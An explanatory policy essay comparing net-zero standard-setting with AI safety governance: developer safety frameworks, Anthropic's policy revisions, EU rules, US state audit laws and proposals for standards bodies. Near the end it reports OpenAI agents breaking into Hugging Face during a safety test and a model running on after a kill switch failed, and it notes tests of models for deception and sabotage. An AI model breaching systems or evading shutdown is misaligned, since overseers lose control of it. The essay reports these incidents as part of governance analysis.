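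Companies are already treating ISO and SBTi as alternatives. In *ISO 14060 Net Zero Standard*, Verco answers the questions it hears most from companies "weighing ISO against SBTi". Any competition will probably be strongest over checking, because checking brings in more money than selling standards. ISO sells its documents for a few dozen francs each, while SBTi now earns most of its income from validation. BSI and other certifiers could offer the same customers a check against ISO 14060, and a company with £15,000 to spend on one outside opinion would have to choose between them and SBTi.

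Private and formal bodies could also divide the work over time. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Net-Zero Governance Conveyor Belt* proposes, much as the UN High-Level Expert Group did, that voluntary initiatives feed into standards and then regulation. IWA 42 partly followed this path. ISO 14060 fits less well, because it goes beyond SBTi's rules in places, and SBTi finished a looser version of its own standard in the same month that ISO opened its draft for comment. Ideas will keep moving from private bodies to formal ones only if the private bodies stay ahead, and SBTi is no longer ahead on long-term targets.

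## Who sets the criteria for AI safety commitments now

AI developers usually publish their voluntary promises about frontier models (their most capable models) as a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. As with net-zero pledges, it matters who writes the criteria, who checks that developers meet them, and what happens after a breach.

Suppose a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $2 billion promises to test whether each new model could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If a model could, the developer won't release it until its filters block 99% of dangerous requests in tests. The next model crosses that line, the filters block only 95%, and a competitor is about to launch. Releasing the model would let through five times as many dangerous requests as the developer promised. (Real frameworks seldom commit to so exact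 a figure.)

### Promises that developers write for themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. More companies had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

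Each signatory decides at what point a risk becomes intolerable, though it may consult its home government. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below that point. The hypothetical developer could keep this promise with a filter threshold of either 99% or 80%. No outside body approves the frameworks, and the commitments contain no procedure for expelling a signatory.

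An earlier commitment had already shown that a breach may have few consequences. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

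A developer can also change the promise itself. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind.

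Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. The industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for, Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that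 unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and companies with net-zero pledges face a milder version of the same problem when their rivals have none. But the argument would also have applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had competitors. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth much.

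The new policy also added a separation between Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and its own plans, regular published reports on the risks of its models, and a procedure for external review of those reports. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presents the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than before, but have less assurance about what the company will do if the reports show serious risks.

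Anthropic kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced its predecessors on 8 July. That pace lets a company correct mistakes quickly in a fast-moving field, but anyone relying on a promise has to check which version applies. SBTi also relaxed some of its criteria in 2026, but only after two public consultations, and no company could relax them for itself. The hypothetical developer, by contrast, could change 99% to 95% one day and release the model the next without breaking its framework.

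### Industry bodies and outside evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to an industry standard-setter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes reports on how to write a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities, and helps its members share information about threats. It doesn't approve its members' frameworks. If it did, the companies would be judging one another, since they fund and govern the forum.

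Independent evaluators examine models. METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research, a British group, tests whether models deceive their users or developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), a government body, tests models before release by agreement with the developers, but neither it nor the other two can stop a release.

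An evaluator could tell the hypothetical developer that its filters block 95% of dangerous requests, or only 70% when the prompts are cleverer. This is useful because the developer's own test may have been too easy. But the developer still decides, through its own framework, whether 70% is good enough.

METR has sometimes gone further and reviewed a developer's whole argument that a model is safe enough. In 2025 it reviewed a report by Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and published where it agreed and disagreed. This review resembles a validation of a single claim, but METR didn't choose the claim or decide what level of risk would be too high, and Anthropic didn't need its approval.

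In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator could notice things that testing a finished model wouldn't reveal, such as a team skipping a check before a deadline. The pledges make it easier to check whether a company follows its own rules, but they don't create common rules, and a company can end access that it granted voluntarily.

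No industry or private body validates AI safety commitments the way SBTi validates climate targets. A developer would have to submit its framework to a body that had written the criteria and was willing to reject the framework and publish the result. Some non-profits, such as the Future of Life Institute, grade developers on their safety practices, but developers don't apply for these grades and have no approved status from these groups to lose if they do badly.

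### What formal standards certify

ISO and IEC already have a certifiable standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which they published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 14001 for the environment. To conform, an organization must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls to deal with them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls to consider, and the organization can leave some out if it explains why.

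The standard contains no threshold for a dangerous capability and no test that a model must pass. The hypothetical developer could therefore be certified whether its filters blocked 99% or 95%. The certifier would look at whether the developer had assessed the risk, given someone responsibility for the filters and followed its own procedures. If the procedures required 99% and the developer ignored them, the certifier could record a nonconformity and eventually withdraw the certificate. If the developer had changed the figure through its normal process for approving changes, the certifier would have no nonconformity to record.

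Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, which is more credible than a first-party claim. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the standard prevented it from doing so. The certificate does not show that Claude is safe, just as an ISO 14001 certificate does not show that a factory is clean.

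Europe is trying to write standards with more legal weight. The EU's AI Act imposes detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two European organizations in which national standards bodies vote, as they do at ISO, was given the task of writing these standards.

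In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, and JTC 21 missed the deadline. Two years would have been short even for ordinary standards, and for more than half of that time the AI Act wasn't final, so the experts were working from a text that kept changing. They could also reuse less from international standards than they had hoped. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that international AI standards mostly treat risk as a risk to the organization's own objectives, whereas the act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard the act requires and had to write another. The experts are unpaid volunteers or on loan from employers, and they disagreed about how far a standard can specify things such as an acceptable risk of discrimination.

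In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without a second vote. Because the standards were late, the EU also postponed the high-risk duties they were meant to support. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

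Even a complete set of these standards would help little with the hypothetical developer's promise, because they cover high-risk systems and the promise is about a general-purpose model that might help someone make a weapon. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and no harmonised standard for them existed when those rules began to apply in August 2025.

### The European code of practice

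The EU filled that gap with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to chair the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. Countries did not vote on each clause. The code took less than a year to write, but it too was published late.

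The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. A signatory must write a framework, define tiers of risk and justify the level it regards as acceptable. But the code names four main dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find anyone qualified or its model is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe.

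The developer in the example would have to send its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office. It could argue in those documents for 95% instead of 99%, but a public authority would read the argument and could ask for more. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $2 billion could be fined up to $60 million.

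Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does. The code therefore has more force than the Seoul commitments, though the developer still sets the actual figure initially.

### What the American state laws leave to the auditor

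US state legislatures now require the frameworks that developers invented. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, and a developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't set the thresholds. GovAI lists it, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the regulations that built on developers' voluntary frameworks. Rules have therefore moved from private bodies into law in AI safety as well, though here the private bodies were the regulated companies themselves.

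Three state laws and one federal declaration from 2026 then turned to auditing:

| Text | Where the auditor's criteria come from | What follows a breach | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The act and the developer's own framework; "generally accepted auditing standards" for the conduct of the audit | Up to $1 million for the developer, then up to $3 million | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Methods that the auditor proposes when it applies for designation | The auditor may lose its designation | State criteria for auditors due by 2028 |
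| California AB 1405 | "Widely recognized industry standards", where they are available | The state may remove the auditor from its registry | Registry from 2029 |
| White House Accord | Standards that the companies will establish together | No penalty | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July, places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework covering ten subjects. One is the developer's approach to using national and international standards, so an ISO standard would bind a company to the extent that the company included it in its framework. Another is the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities.

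The same developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, calls the audit requirement unique to Illinois, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in California or New York.

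The act does not name a body to write the auditing standards. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules that the accountants' professional institute issues for auditing financial statements. They cover how an auditor should plan the work, collect evidence and remain independent. They would not help an auditor decide how many requests about biological weapons a filter should block, so the auditor has to use the developer's framework for that.

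If the hypothetical developer released its model at 95% while its framework required 99%, the auditor should report a deviation and the state's attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's annual revenue. But if the developer first lowered the figure in its framework to 95%, it would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the auditor would then find that it had complied. The developer would also have to summarize its risk assessments and their results when it released the model, so the public might learn about the 95%. It may not make materially misleading statements about any of this.

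Anthropic's revision of February 2026 shows how easily a company could meet such a rule, since it published the new policy and its reasons together. (Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for complying with California's law, so dropping a pledge from its voluntary policy didn't necessarily change the document that the state can enforce.)

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the ordinary plants in the Gujarat experiment did. The Illinois General Assembly ruled out some of the worst conflicts of interest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. The public gets a redacted report. The attorney general is also entitled to a redacted copy on request, although another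 clause of the act implies that the state will hold some unredacted copies.

California's SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. In the version introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists those provisions in the bill's history. A later version would have created a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. A California State Assembly analysis of that version describes audits against an "advanced safety standard."

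The enacted law, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), kept none of this. It gives the job to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria by 2028 for deciding which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. The agency considers existing standards, including those of international bodies, and hears working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. The agency's job is close to accreditation, because it decides which auditors are competent and leaves them to set the criteria for models.

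The agency might designate two auditors, one proposing that a filter should block 99% of dangerous requests and the other proposing 90%. A developer could then hire the auditor with the lower threshold. It could also hire neither, because the law doesn't require developers to use a designated organization or have an audit at all. A California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

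An audit might still matter in court if someone sues a developer over harm from its model. The auditor's use of a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, but it doesn't decide the case, which makes it much weaker than the presumption in the original bill. It does give a developer some reason to choose an auditor that a judge would take seriously.

AB 1405, signed on the same day, regulates the auditors' conduct. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules in full. Auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with the company while auditing it, and nobody who had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months may take part. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and describe the limits of each audit,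 including any evidence they couldn't get.

Registered auditors must list the standards they apply, and the law gives ISO's as one example. They have to follow widely recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor of the hypothetical developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 for the company's management, but would have to use its own procedure for the filters because no comparable standard covers them. The agency can adopt further rules on auditors' independence and competence, so it could eventually set strict requirements for auditors without defining what a safe model is.

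### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and ensure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently. A committee of independent board members is to oversee the other three layers and make sure that problems are fixed.

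The accord is structured as a management system and, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no threshold. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which has the external assessor judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". If the hypothetical developer intended its filters to block 95% of dangerous requests, and they did, the assessor would have no failure to report.

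The companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms for the industry as an instruction to "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

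That is a fair description of who sets the criteria, but the accord asks for more outside checking than the Seoul commitments did. A company that signed both would now be expected to let an external assessor examine its controls and to have board members who receive the assessor's report. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* also reports.

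Illinois already allows for federal rules to replace part of its own. A developer may comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state act if the state designates that document as equivalent. The document must require independent audits, and its rules for reporting serious incidents must be about as strict as those in Illinois, or stricter. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report. The accord calls for audits but sets no rules for reporting incidents, so following it would not exempt a developer from the Illinois act.

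## Arguments for and against moving AI safety criteria into formal standards

Most of the arrangements now in force let an AI developer write, or at least propose, the figures that others check it against. Net-zero pledges began in much the same way, and their criteria then moved to private bodies such as SBTi and partly on to ISO. The argument that AI should follow this precedent has four premises:

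1. Criteria lack credibility if the party they bind writes them.
2. An outside body can acquire the knowledge needed to write them.
3. A formal consensus process makes the criteria more legitimate without making them weaker.
4. Companies will adopt the result.

The first two pull against each other, because the people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them.

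### Criteria that bind their own author

The obvious evidence for the first premise is that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Developers' criteria are also hard to compare. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta's framework requires safeguards only once a model has all the "enabling capabilities" for a threat scenario, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs. If making a weapon takes four difficult steps and a model can help with three, the model might need safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic but not at Meta.

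Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "grading their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. But there is also a reasonable case for letting companies start. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says that writing rules too early may entrench bad policies, while writing them too late may leave society exposed. California's SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims, so that legislators have better evidence for the next law.

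That is a good reason to start with developers' own criteria, but not to keep relying on them, because verification can't show that a company's rule was strict enough.

Several companies could also write the criteria together. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) cites a report that the three developers hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

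No member could then lower a threshold alone just before a launch, which would be an improvement. But the members could still lower it together, and nobody has said what powers the body would have to enforce its standards.

### Who knows enough to write them

ISO could take its carbon budget from climate scientists, who don't work for the steelmakers the budget applies to. AI has no equally developed independent science. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models outgrow the tests and change between measurements. Outside evaluators see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a non-disclosure agreement that covers one release.

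AI auditing is also at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents it reviewed didn't specify who the auditor should be.

ISO's existing vocabulary needs adapting too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses ISO's terms to organize the unsolved problems at each step of managing AI risk, but avoids the term "risk treatment" from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. That term includes accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else. A developer that insured itself against lawsuits over a biological attack would therefore have treated its risk, even though the attack would be no less likely.

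Formal committees can still take up new testing methods. At a meeting in April 2026, ISO and IEC's AI committee considered a Singaporean proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to standardize generative AI testing, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*. The proposal covers how to get comparable results, but not how bad a result has to be before a developer must hold back a model.

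To answer it, a committee would need people who have watched safeguards fail inside a developer. Their employers would have to lend them to the committee, so developers would again be involved in writing the standard. Nguyen and colleagues propose that no AI company fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", but that companies pay for shared testing tools and lend staff to build them. This deals with the financial conflict, though the people writing the definitions would still depend on developers for much of what they know.

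Hassabis, the Google DeepMind chief executive, instead addresses dependence on developers' knowledge in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a federally overseen American standards body that would first design its tests in consultation with developers and later build its own, which developers could not see in advance. Industry would probably provide most of the funding. Neither proposal solves both problems, but a body can reduce its dependence on developers' knowledge over time more easily than its dependence on their money.

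### What countries could agree on

Formal standard-setting may offer more legitimacy in AI than it did for net zero, because one of the main alternatives is an American body funded by American companies. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept such a body as an international arbiter. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* also says that foreign companies' only evident reason to submit would be access to the American market. All these countries would have a vote at ISO.

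It is less certain that the criteria would remain rigorous. ISO's draft net-zero standard is stricter than SBTi's in several clauses, so writing a standard by consensus doesn't always weaken it. But ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that countries have already approved, contains no threshold for dangerous capabilities.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a critique of the EU's approach, argues that fixed standards adapt slowly and encourage companies to look for loopholes. It favors testing a system's performance over checking the company's procedures, and values informal audits such as Bloomberg's investigation of bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend certifying procedures and continuous monitoring, because a model may change soon after it is tested.

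These recommendations are compatible because a standard could require a procedure that consists of repeated performance tests. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. Countries could probably agree to this fairly easily, since it wouldn't commit them to a specific number.

But a weak standard could do harm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns of "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from or even excuses the harm it was meant to prevent. Its example is New York City's law on bias audits, which gives auditors an incentive to be only as independent as the law requires. An ISO label would make audit-washing worse if it led legislators to think no further rules were needed.

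### Whether developers would join

SBTi has validated thousands of companies, whereas only a handful of developers work on frontier AI. A standard-setter could consult them all quickly, but each refusal matters more. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Li, in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, writes that the planned safety body's first round of assessments is expected to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download.

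The effect of a few companies not adopting a standard depends on the risk. If companies responsible for 90% of an industry's emissions adopt a climate standard, the other 10% can't undo their cuts. AI accidents might work similarly, with each careful developer reducing the total risk. But adoption by nine out of ten developers might do very little to prevent misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon and is refused by nine models can try the tenth.

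The usual reply is that governments can make adoption compulsory. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. In November 2026, Australia announced plans to require frontier developers to respond to updated standards, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Such rules in a few large markets could cover nearly every commercial developer, but not people who already have a copy of an open model.

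This reply saves the conclusion but somewhat weakens the fourth premise, since companies would be adopting the standard because they had to. It also makes competition law more important. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" and warned that it could look like "moat digging", or keeping out competitors. An ISO committee is more open than a private meeting of rivals, but the net-zero group held 41 days of meetings, and a start-up would struggle to spare an engineer for that long.

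### Forty-three months

ISO launched IWA 42 in November 2022 and opened the draft of ISO 14060 for comment in June 2026, 43 months later. The evaluator METR found that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have more recently estimated a doubling time closer to four months.

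Dividing 43 by seven gives about six doublings, and dividing it by four gives about eleven. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start, by the end they would be able to do 70-hour tasks at the slower rate, and at the faster rate tasks of about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's full-time work.

| Process | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating IWA 42 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
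| Drafting ISO 14060 up to its public ballot | about 24 | 3.4 | 6 |
| IWA 42 to the draft of ISO 14060 | 43 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| IWA 42 to the expected publication of ISO 14060 | 54 | 7.7 | 13.5 |

These figures call for some caution because METR's tasks are mostly software work, its measurements are unreliable for very long tasks, and a model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to how long it can work. ISO announced its project only in 2024, so it didn't spend all 43 months writing the standard. The second row is a fairer estimate of how long a committee needs once it has started.

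Some parts of a standard also become outdated faster than others. A requirement to test every model before release could last for decades, but a set of 500 questions about pathogens becomes useless once every model can answer them or they appear in training data. Brundage and colleagues think that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, suggests that industry should help adjust standards because large international organizations may be too slow.

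One answer is to use ISO's faster documents. Besides workshop agreements, ISO publishes Technical Specifications, which skip the public enquiry, and its own Publicly Available Specifications, which need only a simple majority and can reproduce a text agreed by an outside organization. ETSI, a European standards organization for telecommunications, first published a technical specification on AI cybersecurity in April 2025, then turned it into a full standard, approved by a vote of national bodies, in January 2026. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* describes the standard as 13 principles and requirements covering a system from design to the end of its life.

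The ETSI standard sets a baseline for ordinary security, where experts largely agree about good practice. IWA 42 took even less time to produce, but its participants left terms such as "relevant" emissions undefined. An AI document written that quickly would probably also leave terms undefined where developers disagreed most.

It would be better to put the procedure in the formal standard, which is slow to change, and leave the figures to a body that can act faster. ISO already does this with currency codes. Countries approved the format of the three-letter codes in ISO 4217, and a maintenance agency adds or retires individual codes without another vote. For AI, Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give this work to the government AI safety institutes. If the institutes agreed on the steps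 for testing a particular danger and each country then built those steps into its own rules, those steps would be a standard in practice.

Few people mind who issues currency codes, but whoever decides how often a filter may fail would face all the pressures described above. Dividing the work would therefore move the dispute to the quicker body. The slow standard could still restrict that body. It could specify who sits on it, require it to publish its reasons, and let it tighten a threshold immediately but loosen one only after several months' notice. Under the notice rule, the hypothetical developer from the previous section could not have had its threshold lowered from 99% to 95% just before a launch.

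### Licensed regulators and auditors

In 2019 Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that AI researchers should take part in ISO and similar bodies. He thought international standards could spread good safety practices and help build trust between countries.

Others preferred private regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments license private organizations to regulate AI companies. Each company would choose a regulator and pay for its service. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, develop the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes, and the regulators would work out how to achieve them. Regulators would compete on things like price and convenience but not on the level of safety, because a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes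 would lose its licence. The attraction is that private firms may invent better ways to test and monitor AI than a ministry could.

The scheme works only if the government can measure the outcomes. One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is access to bank credit, which produces data every day. Biological attacks that used an AI model would be very rare, so a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years.

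*Both eyes open* (2023) identifies another problem, using a mathematical model in which AI companies and regulators copy the most successful strategies. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn how much effort regulators make and adjust to it, which leaves regulators little reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators routinely and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. Someone else would still have to discover what they missed, much as the researchers in Gujarat remeasured the pollution.

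*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting private bodies develop the standards, tests and audits. It argues that AI will change how institutions work, so society should let several organizations experiment and compete instead of choosing one design now. The first version of California's SB 813 had a similar structure. The danger is that developers will pick the most lenient body.

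Brundage and colleagues propose closer supervision of auditors, through an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This non-profit organization could revoke accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

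In 2026 the developers made their own proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Hassabis based his proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought Hassabis's approach was better than direct regulation. Anthropic proposed government testing modeled on aviation.

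The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal specifies federal preemption, which would override state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. OpenAI would benefit from preemption immediately, whereas the less detailed parts, which matter most, would constrain it.

Few of these proposals give ISO a central role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects existing bodies such as ISO and IEC to keep writing AI standards, but most of the recent proposals rely on a new body with government backing and faster procedures.

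### How AI differs from climate

Carbon dioxide emissions from a cement works and a bakery can be added together, and scientists can estimate a limit for the total. ISO therefore didn't have to invent the figures for its draft. AI has no agreed quantity that could be used in the same way. Nobody can say how many dangerous answers the world can tolerate in a year and divide that number among developers. Illinois uses computing power to decide which developers its law covers, but computing power is an input to a model and doesn't measure the harm the model might cause.

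A standard could set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure, but the figure would be harder to justify for AI than for aircraft because AI developers lack comparable data. Aircraft designers conventionally aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they can estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and decades of flights. A committee could still choose a figure for AI, and even an arbitrary threshold would make companies easier to compare, but the committee would have no outside authority to cite if someone asked for a more lenient one.

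Some test results also have to stay secret. SBTi can publish a company's targets without harming anyone, but a report on which phrasing gets past a biological weapons filter would come close to teaching readers how to bypass it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced a national security asset. They suggest publishing ratings, keeping detailed findings between the assessor and the developer, and classifying the most sensitive material. Governments and seven companies took a similar approach in a joint declaration in Paris in November 2026. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*, only non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

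A standard can be public even if the results of testing against it are secret, but readers who can't see the evidence have to trust whoever assessed it. ISO's willingness to let companies check their own claims is therefore harder to defend in AI than in climate, where a journalist can at least compare a company's published figures from year to year.

Mistakes may also be harder to repair in AI. Under the draft of ISO 14060, a company that misses a target can keep its claim for up to three years while it catches up. The extra emissions do lasting damage, but one company's share is small. If a model helped someone release a deadly pathogen, its developer could not make up for it by behaving better over the next three years. A developer also can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

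AI criteria therefore have to work before release, and sometimes earlier. Li recalls that OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test. Fladgate describes a separate incident in September 2026, when an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it. A net-zero verifier can wait for last year's fuel bills, but an AI assessor has to make a prediction, like a validator.

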